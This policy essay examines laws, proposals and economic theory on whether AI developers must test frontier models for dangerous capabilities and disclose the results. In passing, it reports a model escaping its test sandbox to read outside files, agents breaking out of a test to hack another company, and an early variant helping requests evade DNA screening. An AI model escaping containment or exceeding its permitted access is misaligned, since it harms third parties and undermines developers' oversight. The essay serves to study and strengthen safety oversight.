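# Mandatory reporting of dangerous-capability test results by AI developers

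## What dangerous-capability tests are and where a report on them can fail

A dangerous-capability test, which developers also call an evaluation, checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results. For years they did this voluntarily, but several jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, now require them to report at least some of the results to a government or the public.

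Dangerous-capability tests cover many abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and the capacity to act autonomously. Developers' published documents mostly cover biology, cyberattack and AI research, and one test from each of these areas gives an idea of the rest.

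### Three tests

Biology tests mostly measure laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, rests on the hypothesis that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon gets stuck mainly on hands-on work, especially on working out why an experiment failed. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs recorded 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and wrote three questions about each. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Twelve other PhD scientists took the same test. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its reference point, and Astra scored 48.44%.

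The cyberattack example has no score. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and some ordinary debugging tools, and told it to break in. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack that used previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked for an attack on the public version, which took another 12 hours.

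Tests of autonomous AI research measure whether a model could do the work of the people who build it. The concern is that automated research could bring progress fast enough to threaten international security, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. The model scored 78.05%, below the level that OpenAI had set for "High" capability in this field. In November, OpenAI placed the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the High tier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

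### Who tests, when, and what a result sets off

Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, did most of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It generally tests several snapshots of a model during training. For Mythos 5.1, these included a version without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a question, testers learn little about whether it could have answered correctly.

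Outside evaluators have less time with a model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). This is fairly generous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who can often only question a model and read its answers, and who get only days for work that needs weeks.

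Test results have consequences because of capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability that a developer describes in advance, together with the protections it will apply if a model reaches that level. Developers set these out in their safety frameworks, which are their own written rules for severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "if-then commitments". Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the few experts whose skill a novel weapon would require. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include real-time filters on conversations, access controls, and security against theft of the model.

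OpenAI had to act on such a commitment in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. Its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a stated goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra met this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored all uses of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on testing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company held back parts of development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

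OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests under the thresholds they inform, but the developer still has to judge what the combined results mean. Astra passed the marker on three of four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI set provisional markers for the harder biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Thresholds also differ between companies. In the same week of September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its own two cyber tiers, and readers can't tell from the labels alone how far apart the models were. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common definitions, but its proposal for biology still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of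 making a weapon. A law that requires only the developer's verdict therefore yields much less information than one that requires the scores and the reasoning.

### From the test to its reader

A test result can protect people only if someone runs the test, the test measures the capability correctly, the developer reports the result in full, and someone who can act on the report reads it. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other three succeed.

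A report can lack a result because the developer never ran the test. Anthropic skipped its automated tests of AI research ability for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them, so the results were no longer very informative. This choice is defensible, and Anthropic disclosed it, but careful measurement and honest reporting elsewhere can't supply the missing results. A less open company could have skipped the tests without disclosing it.

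A report can fail because the test mismeasured the capability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how and a reference score of 80% based on expert answers. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Its true score lies somewhere between the two. A developer that published only the lower figure, even in good faith, would have shown the model safely below 80% when it may have been above it. Tests can also overstate a capability. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because a variable name in the test environment revealed how many correct answers to expect.

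**The developer reports it fully.** Anthropic tracks how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and has published its conclusion that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. It redacted many of the underlying indicators from the public version of its August 2026 risk report as too sensitive, so public readers have to take the conclusion on trust, even if the measurements are excellent. Readers can at least see that material was redacted, whereas a company that reports its good results and omits the bad ones leaves no visible sign of the omission.

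**Someone able to act reads the report.** *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the US government had no clear office to receive voluntary reports about what AI models could do. A company could have sent in an accurate and alarming result without reaching anyone responsible for responding. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra did reach someone able to act, the model's developer, OpenAI. With one layer of filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The public summary appeared on 2 December, fifteen days after the model's release.

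### Events and test results

Discussions of AI reporting often conflate the duty to report an event, such as an accident or a side effect, with the duty to report what a test found. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines the events in an adverse-event system as harm that has occurred or some other unintended outcome. If a patient has a stroke after taking a new drug, the patient and family know about it and the hospital has a record of it, even if the manufacturer never looks for it.

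A test result exists only if the developer chose to test, which limits what an outsider can find out later. A researcher can count strokes in hospital records, compare that count with the reports that reached the regulator and estimate the share that was never reported. No comparable records exist for a model that could have helped with a weapon but that nobody tested for this ability.

The two duties can overlap, since a test can itself cause an incident. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it.

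Writers on AI policy usually use drug safety and aviation as comparisons. Bommasani and colleagues similarly model event reporting on medical and transport systems. The drug and aviation industries have decades of records under reporting rules, and outsiders can check the reports against outcomes. Clinical trials resemble capability tests in that the company with money at stake produces the evidence before the product goes on sale. Aviation has long experience with persuading people to report their own mistakes when they may be punished for them.

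It is still an open question how much AI developers leave unreported when reporting is compulsory, whether readers can rely on the results they do report, and whether the duty makes them test more or less. Records of side effects and flight incidents are mainly useful for studying under-reporting. They are little help in judging the effect on testing, because side effects can occur whether or not anyone decides to test for them.

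### The case for compulsion and the worry about it

The argument for a legal duty to report starts from developers' knowledge of their own models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the leading laboratories have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Before release, the developer alone decides who may examine the model, the versions without safeguards and the logs of internal use. These companies also stand to lose from a bad result. Astra's cyber rating delayed parts of its development and release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and the company's eagerness to give medical researchers wider access to it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a failed safety test can hurt a company's reputation, so companies may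 prefer tests too lax for their models to fail.

Companies in other industries have kept such silence for a long time. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing doubt in 1954 while their own research confirmed the harm, and that ExxonMobil publicly called global warming projections speculative while its internal models predicted warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra's possible Critical rating the day after reaching that view. Still, in a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures against them. A company that publishes an alarming result today may also lose business to a rival that ran the same test and said nothing, and mandatory reporting would remove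 that disadvantage. Much of the information already exists inside the companies, so reporting it should add little cost.

Some objections are more about who reads the reports than about the duty to report. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that results could reveal new means of attack, or show competitors that they are falling behind and tempt them to cut corners on safety. Confidential reports to a government would address much of this concern. The paper also raises the option of reporting only when a model passes a threshold, but then the absence of a report could mean a safe model, a weak test or no test.

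The more serious worry is that a duty to report results discourages developers from testing. A developer that must report its results but does not have to test can avoid a damaging report by skipping the test. It can also put little effort into the test, get a low score and report it truthfully. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explains that these tests estimate a lower bound on what a model can do. The bound depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the model's best performance with tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A duty to report may also reduce outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if nothing about the review becomes public, though outsiders then cannot judge the review's quality and no public pressure forces the company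 to fix any problems found.

How serious this worry is depends on why developers test. Dangerous abilities often go together with general ability, so a company that wants to sell a good programming model will learn a fair amount about the model's hacking skill whatever the law requires. The worry probably applies more to weapons-related biology, because red-team exercises with specialists cost money and measure an ability no company wants to sell. A law can reduce the problem by requiring the test as well as the report, but it then has to specify how much effort the developer must put into testing.

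## What the laws require developers to test and to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that requires large developers to write a safety framework, follow it, and report the assessments they make under it. None of these laws requires a specific test. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to evaluate their most capable models regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. A Code of Practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sets minimum conditions for these evaluations.

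California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Governor Hochul thought the RAISE Act's original text was not specific enough and agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also resembles the California law but adds a yearly outside audit.

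### Who must report, and about which risks

The state laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and publish a short document about each new model, with details such as its languages and intended uses, but does not have to mention any risk assessment.

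The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, as METR notes in its comparison of the four regimes, updated in July 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. California gives no official that discretion. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Until the legislature acts, the law does not cover a company whose model reaches the same dangerous capability with less computing than the threshold.

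The state laws also define the risk narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid does not obviously fit, because the cyber clause covers only attacks that the model conducts more or less alone. The definition also omits automated AI research, though developers test for it. The EU Code does not limit cyber offence to autonomous attacks, and it also covers harmful manipulation.

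| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions both ways |
| Tests required | None named; the developer's own framework decides | None named; the framework must go into more detail | None named; a yearly audit checks compliance | Evaluation of the model; under the Code, outside evaluation too |
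| Reports about tests | Public transparency report at release; summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California, plus an audit report | Model report before the model goes on the market |
| Who receives them | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency agency; the attorney general | European AI Office; the public only where necessary |
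| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, redacted passages | Same as California | Includes redacted parts of the audit report | Model report, apart from any public summary |
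| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Similar to California's | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### How far the state laws require testing

The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its models internally. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments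 it conducted under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can meet this reporting requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

A company whose framework promises that biologists will test every new model for four weeks, with the safeguards switched off, would break the law if it stopped after a week. A company whose framework promises to consider biological risk by whatever methods seem suitable could probably comply by giving the model a few dozen multiple-choice questions and reporting the score honestly.

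California's legislators knew that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for developers' disclosures. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), notes this and describes the bill as very light-touch. Developers need only explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". On that reading, a company might satisfy the statute by explaining that it does not assess a particular risk at all.

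METR reads the Illinois law more strictly. The law requires a large developer to disclose the risk assessments its framework calls for and their outcomes, so METR concludes that the assessments themselves are compulsory. The same argument should apply to the California law, which has the same structure. It is a good argument against a developer that publishes an empty transparency report, but much less useful against one that tests weakly, because neither statute specifies how many tests to run, which methods to use or how thoroughly to elicit a model's capabilities.

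A developer can also rewrite its framework. In California and New York it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but no official has to approve the new version. A company can therefore lawfully drop a test it finds expensive or embarrassing, as long as it does so publicly. This publicity restrains a company only if its customers, employees or critics read frameworks closely.

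The penalties make specific promises riskier than vague ones. In California, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and for each misleading statement that the law prohibits. Having a weak framework does not itself incur a fine. A prosecutor can compare each precise commitment with the company's conduct, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer general language. The fines are small, however. Even for a company that barely qualifies as "large", $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill.

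SB 53 deals better with selective reporting than with weak testing. A company that ran ten assessments under its framework and left out the two bad results would have published an incomplete report, and perhaps a misleading one. But the law's ban on false or misleading statements exempts any that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an honest report of a low score from a half-hearted test could well qualify.

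The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's law. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York's Department of Financial Services might also use its rulemaking power to require more precise descriptions. The statute itself still lets the developer choose which tests to run.

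Under the state laws, a bad test result, such as one showing that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, is not an incident that a company has to report. The laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour and applies only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

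*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the definition may not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. It also points out that a report in California needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved, whereas the EU Code requires a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events.

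### The EU's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. These requirements apply even if the provider has never promised to test anything.

The Code of Practice describes what an adequate evaluation looks like. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the Act's requirements. Signatories undertake to give their evaluators enough staff, computing power and engineering support. Evaluators should also get versions of the model with minimal safeguards, where such versions exist and security permits. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, twice what METR had with Mythos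 5.1. Its third appendix also says that signatories should match the effort a realistic attacker would make to elicit the model's capabilities, so an evaluation consisting of a few dozen multiple-choice questions would be hard to defend.

According to METR's summary, a signatory should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and again at least every six months for its most capable ones. It need not do so when it releases a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exception is sensible for a minor update because there are few outside evaluators. But if the signatory uses only light testing to establish that the new model is no more dangerous, it may miss a dangerous ability that an outside evaluator would have found.

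The EU and the American states also differ in who sees the results. In California, anyone can read the summary of a developer's assessments on its website. A signatory of the Code sends its model report to the AI Office and publishes a summarised version only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The European public may therefore learn less than a reader in California. The confidential report must contain much more than a California transparency report. It must describe the model's architecture and capabilities, explain how the company identified and analysed the risks, and justify accepting those that remain.

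For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, restrict a model's sale and fine its provider. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This power probably addresses skipped tests more directly than the fine does, because the Commission or its experts may now test for a dangerous ability that the company chose not to look for.

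The European rules make it unlawful to skip a test, but whether testing is rigorous enough remains a matter of judgment, because terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" are open to dispute. A company could run every kind of evaluation that the Code mentions but put too little effort into each, and the AI Office would need considerable technical skill to prove it.

### Internal use and the incentive not to assess

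Developers publish a transparency report when they release a model, so the report doesn't cover a model that only their own staff are using. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In California, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the office there agrees.

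Developers submit these summaries through a secure portal, linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, that also accepts incident reports from companies and the public. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' objections. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a yearly report with anonymised information on incidents, but the statute does not require it to publish anything about the summaries.

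The internal-use summaries may not be shared widely within government either. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries among the documents they may pass on. New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions in some state laws confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security, and the federal government is best placed to act on it.

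The duty also has a gap because a developer must summarise "any" assessment it makes of the risks from internal use, so a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena write that if a reporting obligation begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company is "incentivized to skip risk assessments or to conduct them less rigorously". California's internal-use provision fits that description because it sets no minimum standard and no penalty for having nothing to summarise.

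As a remedy, they would keep reporting but set minimum requirements for the assessment. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems and found them. They favour regular reports over ones tied to a release date because periodic reporting removes the incentive to rush an assessment in the weeks before a launch, a point they credit to METR.

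SB 53 limits a developer's discretion over internal use of its models. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of that use, and the developer must carry out any assessment it commits to there. But the developer still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess. If it committed only to a review "when appropriate," the state would have little to enforce.

The incentive may also be weak in practice, because the reports do companies little harm. A summary that a handful of emergency officials read in confidence won't lose a developer any customers, and SB 53 gives those officials no power to stop the developer from using the model. The company also has its own reasons to find out whether a model might sabotage its systems. Sharing the summaries more widely would make them more useful but also riskier for companies to write. In New York, for instance, the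 office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue developers for breaking the law. Arnold and Llerena argue from incentives and offer no data on what companies have done, so the size of the effect still has to be measured.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 1 January 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must know frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may restrict copying, require confidentiality and insist that auditors read the material on the premises.

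METR describes the audit as procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed a framework, and whether it published the required transparency reports, including summaries of its risk assessments. In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains material departures, recommends corrections and assesses internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public, and to give the state emergency agency and the attorney general the redacted version too.

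Such an audit should be good at catching a company that doesn't follow its own framework. If the framework calls for a biology test on every new model and the company skipped it once, an auditor with access to internal records should notice, though outsiders reading the system card might miss it, particularly if the card describes the other tests at length. The auditor could also expose selective reporting by comparing the published summary with the underlying assessments.

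The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe or whether the tests were any good. For example, Astra's score on OpenAI's multiple-choice biology test depended heavily on how its refusals were counted. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran the test and published the result, but would not have to say which way of counting better reflects the model's ability. The auditor also does not have to object if a company sets its danger thresholds too high. A developer that promises little in its framework will find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a great deal.

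An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition.

### Federal proposals

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to report their training runs, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the planned official guidance on testing existed, they had to report the results of any relevant red-teaming "that the company has conducted". A company that had conducted none therefore had no results to report, and California's internal-use provision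 has the same gap. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The most developed replacement is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days. A federal official could then reject a framework that promised only to consider biological risk using suitable methods. The bill itself does not list the tests, so how much testing it required would depend on the regulations.

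A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which Illinois's auditors will not do. It would report to the government and the company at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings.

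The bill also fixes part of the incident definition. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody had been killed or injured. The maximum fine is again $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that withheld a report for a month could owe about $30 million. In return, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. This would probably override most of the three state laws' requirements.

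Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee session on the bill in September and new language on containing models. By mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected (St. George, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors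 will have to reintroduce it.

A shorter proposal would make a dangerous capability reportable in itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), an unnumbered draft by Representative Moran dated 23 June, would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models it covers, based on capability thresholds or other measures. Developers of those models would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred. Such activity includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, abilities that could materially help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and incidents that only luck prevented. A developer whose tests revealed a dangerous biological capability would therefore have to report it to the government within a week, even if it never released the model.

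The draft combines this duty with limited immunity for developers that report. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. They could also pursue the developer over the underlying conduct if they had independent evidence. Failing to report could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day.

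These terms should make a developer more willing to report a bad result it already has, but they do less to make it look for one. The draft doesn't require testing, and the seven days begin only when the developer knows or reasonably believes there is something to report, so a developer that never measured its model's skill in biology might never have to report it. The immunity reduces the legal risk of finding a dangerous capability, and the daily fine penalizes a developer that finds one and doesn't report it, but a developer that doesn't test largely avoids both the risk and the fine.

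## What economic theory predicts when test results must be disclosed

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how a duty to disclose affects the decision to test, mostly for ordinary products such as used cars and medicines. In their models, a seller can learn something about its product that buyers would like to know, and the law either requires the seller to disclose it or lets the seller choose. In the earliest models, sellers disclose everything even without a law.

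### Why silence might count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. If there were seven, the seller would have promised seven and charged more, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. A seller who promises nothing gets the price of an empty box, so the seller does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

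Economists call this process unravelling. Golding (1982) goes through it step by step in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and at first nobody discloses it. Buyers pay every seller for average quality, 0.5. Sellers above 0.5 gain by disclosing, and once they do, the average among the rest falls to 0.25. Those above 0.25 then disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller is silent.

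Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show. If showing data costs nothing and the buyer can tell when some is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about the missing data, so the salesman should show all of it.

Grossman distinguished a law against lying from a law that compels disclosure, and unravelling needs only the first. If the argument held for AI, California would have needed only SB 53's ban on false statements. Customers and officials would assume that a developer that published no biology result had a model that did alarmingly well on the test, so every developer with a less alarming result would publish it.

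### When silence could mean "not tested"

Buyers know that the apple seller has counted, but they often can't know whether an AI developer has run a particular test. Golding studied this problem by assuming that a test is sometimes inconclusive, so that some sellers don't know their own quality. A seller with a bad result can then pretend to be one of them. Buyers and officials will rarely catch such a seller, because it can always claim that it never ran the test.

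Sellers who truly have no result offer average quality as a group, which raises the price buyers will pay any silent seller. Golding's equations give the quality below which sellers earn more by hiding their results. If a quarter of sellers don't know their quality, the rest hide results in the bottom third of the range. Half of all sellers are then silent, and half of those are hiding a result. Even if only 1% of sellers lack a result, the others can hide roughly the worst 9% of results.

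Unravelling can also stall because readers are too trusting. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

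Readers of AI developers' reports seldom get such feedback. If a company hides a biology result, it may never come out, so readers don't learn to be suspicious the next time a result is missing. An outside evaluator who reads these documents regularly may do better than the receivers in the experiment, but I would not expect a customer who reads one system card a year to. Untested products and trusting readers are both reasons to make disclosure compulsory.

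### What compulsion does to the decision to test

In Grossman's market, the seller already has the information, but in Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the seller decides whether to test. They found that, paradoxically, the seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory.

The test is free in the model, and the paradox follows from how buyers interpret silence. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller loses nothing by testing, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this, so they assume that every seller has tested and that a seller that publishes nothing got the worst result. A seller has to publish a result to avoid this suspicion. If the law requires disclosure and everyone obeys it, buyers infer that a seller that publishes nothing has no result. They treat its product as average, and a seller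 that is content with this has no need to test.

This result depends on buyers being as suspicious as Grossman assumed. If buyers are more trusting, as many receivers were in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a voluntary regime would lead to less testing and disclosure than Matthews and Postlewaite predict.

#### When testing costs money

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, made the test costly, with a cost that differs between firms and that outsiders can't see. A firm starts out not knowing *h*, the average harm its product will cause. It can pay to find out and can prove the result to buyers, who will pay less for a product they expect to harm them. If the firm must disclose what it finds, the test is worth this much to it, before its cost:

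E[profit(*h*)] − profit(E[*h*])

Here E means the average over all possible values of *h*. The first term is the average profit of a firm that learns *h* and always tells buyers. The second is the profit of a firm that hasn't tested, whose buyers assume average harm.

The difference is always positive in this model, because a firm that knows *h* can set a better price. Suppose that profit is (10 − *h*)², which fits a straight-line demand curve, and that *h* is equally likely to be 2 or 6. An untested product has an expected harm of 4 and earns 36. A tested product earns 64 if *h* is 2 and 16 if *h* is 6, an average of 40. The test is worth the difference of 4, so a firm will test only if testing costs 4 or less.

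The test is worth much more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is required. Suppose that two-thirds of firms test and those with bad results keep quiet. Half of the silent firms then have a product that tested as harmful and half haven't tested, so buyers expect a harm of 5 and a silent firm earns 25. A firm that tests now earns 44.5 on average, since a bad result lowers its earnings less when it can be hidden. A firm that doesn't test earns 25, instead of the 36 it would earn under a duty to disclose, because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. The test is therefore worth 19.5, nearly five times as much as under the duty, and most of the increase comes from buyers' suspicion of untested products.

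Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gets bad results published, but voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and so to more good results. They could not find a simple rule for when one is better than the other.

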